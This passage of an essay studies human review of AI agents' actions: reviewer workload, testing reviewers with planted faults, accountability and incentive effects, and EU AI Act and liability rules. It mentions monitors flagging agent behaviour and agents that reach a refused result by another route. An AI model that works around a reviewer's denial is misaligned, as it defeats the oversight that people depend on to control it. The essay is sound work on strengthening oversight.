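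Shorter shifts, breaks and rotation between tasks are still only proposals for reviewing agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that these measures don't depend on a tired person's judgement. But if they cut each reviewer's useful time from six hours to four, the company needs 42 reviewers instead of 28. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, also suggests rotating reviews among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" and occasionally bringing in outside experts. These ideas cost little to try, but the article offers no results.

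A second reviewer who read everything would double the work. If two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. However, two people who see the same incomplete summary will tend to miss the same things, and the two-person crews in the flight simulator did no better than individuals. It would make more sense to give the second reviewer different information and have them check only the irreversible actions. If there are 50 of those a day, the extra work is about eight hours.

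Sometimes no review arrangement is worthwhile, because checking an agent's work would take longer than having a person do the whole job. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the hypothetical example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them.

If reviewers still have too much work, the deployer can cap it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes that institutions plot reviewers' error rates against their daily workload, separately for each type of task, and keep the workload below the point where errors start to rise. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly call for minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions. Neither paper tests its proposal. With a cap, overload causes delays, which managers will notice and complain about, rather than less careful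 reading, which they may never notice.

### The company that doubled its output

All of this assumes that less human review lets more harm through. The best evidence against this comes from the software company that He et al. studied. The average active developer there proposed 21 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that automated reviewers checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next two weeks.

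The company could have moved people away from routine changes with little visible harm, whatever kept reversals down. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a person must look at everything.

But counting reversals misses defects that nobody has traced and those that developers fix with a new change. He and colleagues say their measures also miss incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Reversing a change doesn't always undo the harm either. The furniture shop could reverse the command that deleted its column, but the column would come back empty, without the customers' bank references.

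The reversal rate is a poor way to detect rare disasters. Suppose developers reverse 2% of changes, and one change in 10,000 does serious damage. If serious damage became twice as common and developers reversed every damaging change, the reversal rate would rise from 2.00% to 2.01%, which is too small a rise to notice in a chart. The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden fall in ordinary code quality, but weak evidence about the failures deployers most want a reviewer to catch.

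Counting how many changes people review also doesn't show how thoroughly they review them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code review in open-source AI projects. Among changes with no detected AI use, the share that a person reviewed stayed at about 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of their earlier rate. Regular contributors were submitting far more code, so reviewers may have written as many comments as before, across more code. Even so, a manager who tracked only the share reviewed would have missed the drop in comments per line.

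### Planted faults

The most direct way to find out what reviewers catch is to plant known bad requests in their real queue and block those requests from running even if approved. Pistillo and colleagues describe two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those from real patients or face sanctions, and the regulator knows the test samples' results but the laboratory doesn't.

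AI companies have tested their monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the employees who read what the monitors flag. They report that Anthropic did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's planted-command study, in which only 13.6% of hired testers refused, tested people using a coding agent rather than employees who review flags.

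If a reviewer misses a share $p$ of faults, the chance that she catches $n$ in a row is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A reviewer who misses 10% of errors would catch 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time. So if she catches all 29, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 10%. To show that it is below 5%, she would have to catch 59 in a row, and for 1%, 299. If she catches only 28 of the 29, the deployer can say only that her miss rate is below about 15%. To show that it is below 10% despite one miss, she would have to catch 45 out of 46.

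Giving each reviewer 29 planted faults, at one per working day, takes about six weeks. With 28 reviewers, the fictional company would add 28 requests a day to its 1,009, which is less than 3% more work. If it instead spread 29 faults across the whole team, it would learn something about the team's average but almost nothing about any one reviewer.

Planting harmful requests can also change the miss rate it is meant to measure. The company's queue contains 9 harmful requests in 1,009, or about 0.9%. Adding 28 planted ones raises the share to about 3.6%. People find a larger share of bad items when bad items are more common, so the test itself may improve the reviewers' performance. That is a benefit if the planting continues, but if it stops after six weeks, the measured miss rate will probably be lower than the true rate afterward.

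The deployer also needs to count refusals of harmless requests, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted fault.

A low catch rate doesn't show why people missed the faults. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their real workload with what they catch when they have enough time. Adding a third condition, in which an expert looks at the same requests, would help to separate the causes. Here are three patterns that the fictional company might find:

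| Normal queue | Same reviewers, an hour per request | Database engineer, an hour per request | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% caught | 85% | 90% | Too little time or attention |
| 30% caught | 35% | 90% | Missing expertise |
| 30% caught | 35% | 35% | Missing evidence |

In the first pattern, the company still doesn't know whether time or attention was the problem, because a reviewer given an hour to study one request is also less tired and more suspicious than usual. To find out, the company could repeat the test with the normal ten minutes at the start of a shift. In the third pattern, disciplining the reviewers would be absurd, since an expert with an hour did no better.

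Reviewers who catch planted faults may still miss real ones. The statistics apply only if the planted faults resemble the failures the deployer worries about, and people can plant only faults they have thought of. If the furniture shop had thought to plant a deletion that would break a monthly finance program, it would already have known that its approval screen should list such programs. Catch rates can also vary enormously between faults, as they did in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, so catching 29 planted mass deletions is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch an unusual payment. Reviewers who suspect a test may also look harder than usual, which is why Pistillo and colleagues think such tests overstate real detection.

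It is safer to generalize from reviewers' failures than from their successes. If reviewers miss most of the faults the deployer anticipated, they are unlikely to do better with the ones it didn't.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed fault as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, rotation or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Coney would share anonymized results with the whole team. Whether employers should reward people for catching planted faults depends on how people respond to being judged.

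### Other signs of a nominal sign-off

Testing reviewers with planted faults takes weeks, but the deployer's existing records can offer some clues sooner. But a high approval rate, as Kasneci and Kasneci note, could mean either that the model is good or that the review is only ceremonial. At the fictional company, perfect reviewers would approve 99.1% of requests. Reviewers who refused 9 requests a day at random would have the same approval rate, but would stop a harmful action only about once every 12 days.

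A reviewer's record of refusals is more informative if the deployer knows roughly how many harmful requests she receives. With 36 requests a day, a reviewer at the company sees a harmful one about every three days. If she reviews carefully enough to catch 80% of them, the chance that she stops nothing in a month is below 1%, so a month without a refusal should worry her manager. If harmful requests were a hundred times rarer, she would have about an even chance of not seeing one all year, so a year without a refusal would be little evidence that she was reviewing poorly.

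The time a reviewer spends is useful mainly for detecting approvals given without reading the log. Nobody can read several hundred lines in eight seconds, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have spent them on something else. Even a reviewer who makes a real effort can miss a fault, as did the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study who ran checks that could not have exposed it.

A better test is how the reviewer's time varies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

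*Queue & AI* models a reviewer who weighs the value of her time against the harm an error would do. She doesn't check drafts below some level of risk, which depends on how valuable her time is. Above that level, each doubling of the risk adds the same number of minutes to her checking time. As a rough guide, then, some quick approvals are reasonable, but it is worrying if a reviewer spends the same twenty seconds on everything.

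Another test is to ask reviewers to explain their decisions afterwards. Bodkin and colleagues propose a formal version for AI companies, called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and for perhaps ninety minutes. The contributors can't use AI to produce their answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to answer. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it.

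No one has piloted the audits yet. The formula used for planted faults also gives the number of audits needed. If contributors would fail a quarter of audits, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues consider the objection that their audits would create scapegoats. They reply that technical staff are supposed to understand and control what they contribute, that the team shares the responsibility, and that a failed audit must not lead to discipline or a worse performance review. This is a good answer for people who direct an agent's work, but it is less convincing for an employee who approves other people's requests, because she may have had no chance to gain that understanding.

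A deployer could adapt the idea for reviewers by picking a few approvals at the end of each shift and asking the reviewer what the command would have changed and what would have made her refuse. It should ask on the same day, since an honest reviewer will have forgotten most of her requests within a month. A reviewer who can't answer probably didn't examine the request. The test may still pass a reviewer who missed something, since the evening-shift reviewer could have explained exactly why she approved the column deletion.

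Finally, the deployer should check whether a refusal changes what happens. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* represents the system as a branching tree of possible steps and strictly defines a "real query" as a question to a person whose different answers can lead to different outcomes. Halting the system doesn't count as an outcome. For example, a route planner makes a real query if it offers a driver several routes, but not if it offers only one to accept or reject. By this definition, the furniture shop's approve and stop buttons amount to "trivial monitoring". The name is a little misleading, since the paper accepts that being able to stop a system is crucial for safety.

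A more practical test of an approval queue is whether the harm still happens after a reviewer refuses an action. The deployer could check how many of the last fifty refused actions went ahead anyway within a week, perhaps because an engineer reran the command. The deployer should check for the same results as well as the same commands. Salerno and colleagues ask what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. Such a workaround is fine if the reviewer objected only to the method, but not if she objected to the result.

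A refusal can also come too late or take effect too slowly. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. A log that recorded only when the review began would make the oversight look almost immediate.

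## Whether blame and reward make reviewers more careful

An employer that plants faults to test its reviewers may find that they miss most of what they should catch. Many managers would respond by making each reviewer personally accountable for what she approves, and there is a good argument for doing so. At the furniture shop, approving a request clears it from the queue, while stopping it causes a delay and perhaps an argument with an engineer. If a reviewer never faces consequences for approving a bad command, the easiest way to get through her shift is to approve requests without reading them.

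Sharing a job with software may also make people feel less responsible for the result. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computer systems diminish users' sense of moral responsibility. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compare this to the way people in a group leave responsibility to their co-workers and put in less effort.

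People can underestimate a automated aid's accuracy and still follow it when it is wrong. In the flight simulator experiment with 80 students that *Automation* describes, those with an automated aid thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They knew that their gauges were always accurate. Yet when the aid contradicted the other instruments, the average student followed the aid in about four cases out of six. People who doubt the aid but don't check it may need a reason to do so, and having to explain themselves later could provide one.

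### Experiments on accountability

The best-known test of this idea is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), which also used simulated flights. Participants showed less automation bias when the researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. According to Kupfer and colleagues, these participants also did more to verify the system's recommendations, which seems to be why they did better.

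The effect has not appeared reliably with other people and tasks. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots, imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots are already accountable for their flying every working day. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

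Kupfer and colleagues had people select job applicants with the help of a dashboard that made recommendations. They told some participants that the system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from 52 students who did a simulated combat identification task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

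These results may differ because being told "you are responsible" has a much weaker effect than expecting to justify a decision to someone. A sentence in the evening-shift reviewer's contract is closer to the reminder that failed. Participants in the experiments also faced little more than an evaluation or an awkward conversation with a researcher. The experiments therefore give some support to asking reviewers to explain their decisions, but they don't test whether the threat of dismissal or public blame makes anyone more careful.

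### What reviewers answer for, and to whom

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgment.

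Blame after a failure meets few of these conditions. The finance director cares about the missing refunds, not about how the reviewer read the command. The reviewer's manager may know little about databases, and if he circulates weekly figures on the length of the queue, she knows he wants it kept short.

People who know what their audience wants tend to provide it. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, attended by staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. If a reviewer answers to the head of the engineering team, accountability could make her more careful to avoid delays.

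Accountability can also worsen people's judgment even as it makes them work harder. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that accountable participants were more prone to the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of useful evidence. A reviewer who reads the whole log because she fears blame might let forty reassuring but irrelevant entries outweigh the one about the refunds program.

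Employers can also judge people on how they decided (process accountability) or on how things turned out (outcome accountability). Much of the experimental research favours process accountability, although Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out blind spots in it. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability improved judgments when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Clues often depend on each other when people review commands. For example, the refunds program's log entry matters only because the command deletes a column that the program reads.

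Judging reviewers on their process makes more sense when failures are rare, because outcomes are then mostly luck. Suppose each reviewer sees one disastrous request a year and has an 80% chance of catching it. Each year, about one in five reviewers will let a disaster through and be blamed for it, although they did their work as well as the others.

### When to stop an action

Even a reviewer who reads everything has to decide how much risk is too much. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell harmful actions from harmless ones) from the criterion (how much evidence she needs before she acts). The best criterion depends on how good or bad each possible outcome would be (*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, 2023).

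Let $d$ be the cost of stopping a harmless action, $L$ the loss from approving a harmful one, and $p$ the probability that this action is harmful, given what the reviewer has seen. Stopping it costs $(1-p)d$ on average, and approving it costs $pL$. She should therefore stop it when

$$p>\frac{d}{d+L}.$$

If a needless stop costs the company 100 and a harmful action costs it 1,000,000, the company gains from stopping any action with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. But the reviewer may respond to the consequences for herself. If missing a harmful action is 100 times as bad for her as a delay, which brings complaints and missed targets, her threshold is about 1%.

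Suppose the reviewer thinks a request has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful. The company's expected loss is 1,000 if she approves it and about 100 if she stops it. Her own expected loss is 0.1 if she approves it and about 1 if she stops it, so she approves it. In the queue at the fictional company from the staffing example, about 0.9% of requests are harmful, which is still too low for stopping them to be better for her. She could therefore approve them all unread, but the company should want each one stopped unless somebody has good evidence that it's safe.

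Now suppose a miss would end her career, which she counts as a loss of 1,000,000, while a delay is still a loss of 1. Her threshold falls to one in a million, so she stops almost everything. She would refuse an action with a one in 100,000 chance of harm, even though approving it would cost the company only 10 on average and stopping it would cost 100. Her manager would probably send requests to someone less cautious.

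Heavier blame lowers the level of suspicion at which a reviewer refuses an action. This can correct a level that was too high, or push it far too low. If she has no evidence to distinguish harmful actions from safe ones, heavier blame will only make her refuse more of both.

### The cost of reading carefully

The stopping rule assumes that the reviewer has read the request, but reading takes effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh this effort against the benefits when deciding whether to check an AI's answer.

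Let $c$ be what it costs a reviewer, in time and tedium, to read a request carefully instead of skimming it. Suppose careful reading raises her chance of catching a harmful request from 10% to 60%, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. If she pays a penalty $P$ for each miss, careful reading saves her an average of

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times(0.6-0.1)\times P=\frac{P}{20{,}000}$$

per request. This exceeds $c$ only if the penalty is more than $20{,}000c$. If reading carefully costs her the equivalent of one minute's pay, the penalty has to be more than eight weeks' pay.

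Now suppose that one request in 50 is a planted fault, and she gets a reward $R$ for each one she catches. Careful reading earns her an extra

$$\frac{1}{50}\times(0.6-0.1)\times R=\frac{R}{100}$$

per request, so a reward of more than $100c$ is enough. At one minute's pay per request, that is an hour and forty minutes' pay for each fault she catches. Because a careful reviewer catches 60% of the planted faults, the employer would pay her about $1.2c$ per request.

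The difference is so large because planted faults are 200 times as common as real ones in this example. Real faults are more common among actions flagged by a good monitor. A penalty of about $224c$ would be enough if 9 in 1,009 requests were harmful, as at the fictional company. The effort problem is therefore worst for people who check unfiltered or unflagged actions.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether people's final answers are correct, the pay needed to maintain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Random spot checks don't solve this, because the AI will have got nearly all the checked items right. They propose planting faults and paying a bonus for correcting them, so that effort depends on the bonus and on how common the planted faults are, not on the AI's accuracy.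 They tested this only in simulations, with workers who behave as the model assumes.

According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an employer who finds careful review too expensive might reasonably accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The piece builds on a paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon.

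A reviewer can also choose how long to check. In a model from Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a share $q$ of an AI's drafts contains an error, finding an error takes $k$ minutes on average, and missing one costs $S$ minutes more than fixing it. The best time to spend checking is

$$k\ln\frac{qS}{k},$$

or zero if this is negative. With $q=0.1$, $k=5$ and $S=590$, it is about 12 minutes. A worker who bears only a tenth of the extra cost, so that $S=59$, would check for about 50 seconds. Underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten has the same effect in this formula. When Lijo misled an AI reviewer in that way, it checked seven fewer of nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently.

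### What the effort calculation leaves out

The most serious omission is needless refusals, since a reviewer could collect every reward by refusing everything. With a reward of $200c$, a careful reviewer gains $1.4c$ per request after subtracting her effort, while one who refuses every request unread gains $4c$. To make careful reading the better choice, the penalty for each needless refusal has to exceed about $2.7c$, even if the careful reviewer never refuses needlessly.

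The calculation also assumes that she cares only about rewards and penalties. Many reviewers don't want customers to lose their money, and some take pride in careful work. A bonus might strengthen these motives or replace them. She may not know how common harmful requests are, or she may recognise the planted ones. Even if a penalty persuades her to open the log, she may still miss line 240, because attention isn't entirely a choice.

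Finally, careful reading may help little or not at all. If it raises the reviewer's catch rate from 10% to only 11%, the penalty has to exceed $1{,}000{,}000c$. If what she reads contains no evidence of the problem, no penalty gives her a selfish reason to read it carefully.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, paid 180 participants to classify distorted images with advice from an AI. One group got 6 pence for every correct answer. A second got 3 pence, plus 3 more if they solved the image themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer. A third got 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving an image themselves only when the AI's confidence was low.

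The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved performance, while the flat bonus led people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. So a bonus can make people less likely to rely on an AI when they shouldn't, but only if it rewards the right behavior. The participants were sorting pictures for pennies under a five-minute limit, so the study provides little evidence about how large a bonus an employed reviewer would need.

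### Changing the job instead of raising the penalty

In the stopping example, the reviewer's threshold was a hundred times too high. The employer could correct it by raising her penalty for a miss from 100 to 10,000 or by cutting her penalty for a delay from 1 to 0.01. Both changes have the same effect on the threshold, which is the best argument for protecting people who stop work. A reviewer should be able to refuse an action in good faith without a mark on her record, and an engineer who disagrees should have to take it up with someone else.

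A target for requests handled per hour does the opposite. It discourages refusals if they take longer to process than approvals, and it raises $c$ because careful reading puts the reviewer further behind. If a target doubles $c$, the penalty or reward needed to motivate careful reading doubles too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets, rewarding good oversight, and separating reviewers from anyone who benefits when an action goes ahead. At the furniture shop, this separation would mean that the head of the team whose agents are waiting doesn't write the reviewer's appraisal. The advertising study gives the idea some indirect support, since it found that people adapt to those they answer to, but nobody seems to have tested it with reviewers of agents.

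A shop can judge a reviewer's process by asking her at the end of a shift to explain a few of her approvals, which can also expose a nominal sign-off. This comes much closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions than an inquiry after a failure does, provided the person asking understands databases and doesn't reveal his own opinion first. She may learn to give answers that only sound thorough, but the shop can check for this by comparing her explanations with her results on planted faults.

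### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Blame also affects what people do after a mistake. The column deletion did no visible harm for nine days. If the reviewer had had doubts the next morning, she could have asked the database engineer to check it, and he might have restored the column before the refund run. But asking would have drawn attention to her approval, and the more blame she expected, the more reason she had to keep quiet.

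American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 through a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes details that could identify the people involved. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

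In 2001, Denmark changed its law to protect people who report aviation incidents. In the following year, its air traffic control service received 980 reports, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network. More incidents alone can't explain an increase that large, so controllers must previously have left most incidents unreported.

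A rise in reports doesn't show that accidents have fallen. Flying has become much safer for many reasons, including better aircraft and training, so it's hard to say how much reporting contributed. More reports can also make a good workplace look bad. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that those with better-rated nurse managers recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them.

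Reviewers of AI actions would have plenty to report, such as summaries that left something out, requests that lapsed before they could read them, and approvals they later regretted. Anonymity would be difficult because the log already records who approved each action. Their employer can instead promise not to punish reviewers for what they report, but they will believe this only if the employer keeps the promise after an expensive mistake.

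### Negligence, surveillance and gaming

The aviation schemes that make such promises allow punishment for some conduct. Denmark's law gave no protection for sabotage or for negligence due to alcohol or drugs, and it made failing to report an incident punishable. Safety specialists call this approach a "just culture", meaning that an organisation treats honest mistakes as information but still punishes recklessness. Critics worry that these promises protect people who don't do their jobs. They would be right about a rule that excused everything, because a reviewer who knew she would never be punished would have less reason to be careful.

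The hard cases are habits that fall between the two. One common test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised, is whether a similarly qualified colleague might have done the same thing in the same situation. This test would clear everyone in a department where nobody opened the requests, as would a negligence standard that treats whatever is usual as reasonable. In that case, the shop should first warn the whole department and fix whatever makes reading the requests impractical. A reviewer who still doesn't open her requests has little reason to complain if she is disciplined.

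Measuring reviewers creates problems too. Mitchell and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for it. If the shop rewards time spent on each request, reviewers can leave requests open while they do something else. If it rewards catching planted faults, they can warn each other when one appears. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes as planted faults, because they are hard to recognise without checking the output. This makes gaming harder, but a reviewer may remember a mistake she has seen before.

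The surveillance objection is harder to answer, because an employer can't reward individual reviewers without recording what each of them catches. The employer could pay the bonus and then delete the individual results, keeping only the team's average for staffing and training decisions. It would then have no record of missed tests to use against a reviewer after a real failure, but it would also lose the evidence that could clear her by showing that her colleagues miss the same kind of fault. She could keep a copy of her own results and decide whether to show them to anyone.

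## What the law asks, and who should answer

After a serious failure, a regulator may ask whether the company set up its oversight properly, and the people harmed may seek compensation. Both usually pursue companies rather than employees. But a company that pays every fine and claim can still dismiss the reviewer whose name is in the log, even when the legal duty to prevent the harm fell on the company.

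### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" AI systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, credit scoring and asylum. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

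According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

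According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

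Neither article limits how many decisions a person may face in an hour. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a reviewer with forty requests an hour would have to argue that she lacked "necessary support". Some companies seem to accept very little as proof of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that cite an organisational chart to prove they have assigned it.

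The duties in both articles fall on companies, so a reviewer who misses something does not breach them herself. But neither article stops her employer from disciplining her. The Act allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers, as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text. A trade union could therefore negotiate a limit on the queue.

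### When the duties start, and whom they miss

As of December 2026, neither article applies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

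The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, also weakened a duty that already applied to every deployer. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. This may be the only one of these duties that the furniture shop has towards its reviewer. Annex III does not list database maintenance, so Articles 14 and 26 would not cover her queue even in 2028.

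If the shop's agent ranked job applicants instead, the two articles would probably apply, unless the provider relied on an exception. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers can decide for themselves that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a human assessment. A person may still defer to such a system, but the Act's safeguards against automation bias would not apply to it.

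According to Pistillo (2025) in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, it is an open question whether the Act covers AI developers' internal use of their own agents. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". It also applies to organisations in the Union that use an AI system under their own authority. An American developer whose staff in Dublin use an internal agent could therefore fall under it.

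The main counterargument is that the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A developer might argue that this exemption covers an agent that automates its research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo also suggests borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small experiment on how models fail might be exempt, while an agent that helps to build the next commercial model would not be.

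Even if Pistillo is right, this may not help the people who read monitors' flags at an AI company. The oversight articles apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III does not list writing software or running experiments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but that requirement does not limit how many flags one employee has to read.

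### What the automation-bias clause can achieve

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They welcome the attention to the problem but doubt that the clause can do much as written.

Article 14 binds providers, who control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty because Article 14 helps to define the competence and support that Article 26 requires. This reading is plausible, but it is not stated in the text.

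Providers may also treat the clause as a duty to display a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A warning alone would probably not make it effective, since in experiments even training did not fully protect people from automation bias.

A breach could bring a substantial fine, but it would be hard to prove. A single decision rarely shows automation bias, since someone who accepts wrong advice may have weighed it and found it convincing. Re-creating the conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers knew about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Such records could help a reviewer by showing that she had forty requests in an hour, but a lawyer could also use them to show that she spent only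 eight seconds on the disputed request.

Sometimes people do not agree on the right decision. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider considers a hiring system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who approves the list may have deferred to the software, or may reasonably have decided that the numbers were too small to mean much.

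The clause might also encourage the opposite mistake. The Act does not mention people's tendency to distrust software, so a provider that fears a fine has some reason to design a system whose overseers reject too much. The needless refusals would then harm the deployer, and might also harm applicants who are wrongly turned down.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the requirements can change with the evidence. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement might be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose that burden on every high-risk system. For approval queues, the burden may be smaller than they fear, because planting faults to test reviewers can add little to the workload.

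An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, deals more directly with nominal sign-offs. Article 22 restricts significant decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the automated score decisively shaped the lender's final decision, even though a person at the lender had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated even when the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. The ruling protects loan applicants, not reviewers, and has no bearing on the deletion of a database column. But it gives courts a precedent for examining how much an automated output shaped a decision that a person formally approved.

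### Who pays and who loses

The furniture shop owes its customers their refunds, whoever approved the deletion. If an agent's mistake harms someone who has no contract with the company, the company may still have to pay, because most legal systems can hold an employer liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. English and American lawyers call this vicarious liability. The details vary between countries, and German law, for instance, sometimes lets an employer avoid liability by showing that it chose and supervised the employee with care.

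A company is generally vicariously liable for a reviewer's conduct only if she did something wrong. If nobody in her position could have caught the failure, she was not negligent, and the company is not vicariously liable. The injured person can still sue the company for its own negligence in running a bad review process, but the company holds much of the evidence about staffing and design. It may be easier to prove that a named employee approved a command in eight seconds. A claimant with no grudge against the reviewer can therefore have a financial reason to argue that she was careless.

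The reviewer may also be personally liable, although claimants rarely sue someone who cannot pay. In some places, her employer could try to recover its costs from her. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court held that a lorry driver who had carelessly injured his father, a fellow worker, had to reimburse their employer. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or deliberate misconduct. German labour courts usually let employers recover nothing for slight negligence and only part of the loss for ordinary negligence.

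The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, which now include software and AI systems, even if nobody was careless. Pistillo quotes a recital that excludes free and open-source software from non-profits, unless they supply it commercially. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that somebody else contributed to the harm, so an AI developer whose defective agent injured someone could not owe less by blaming the reviewer who approved the action.

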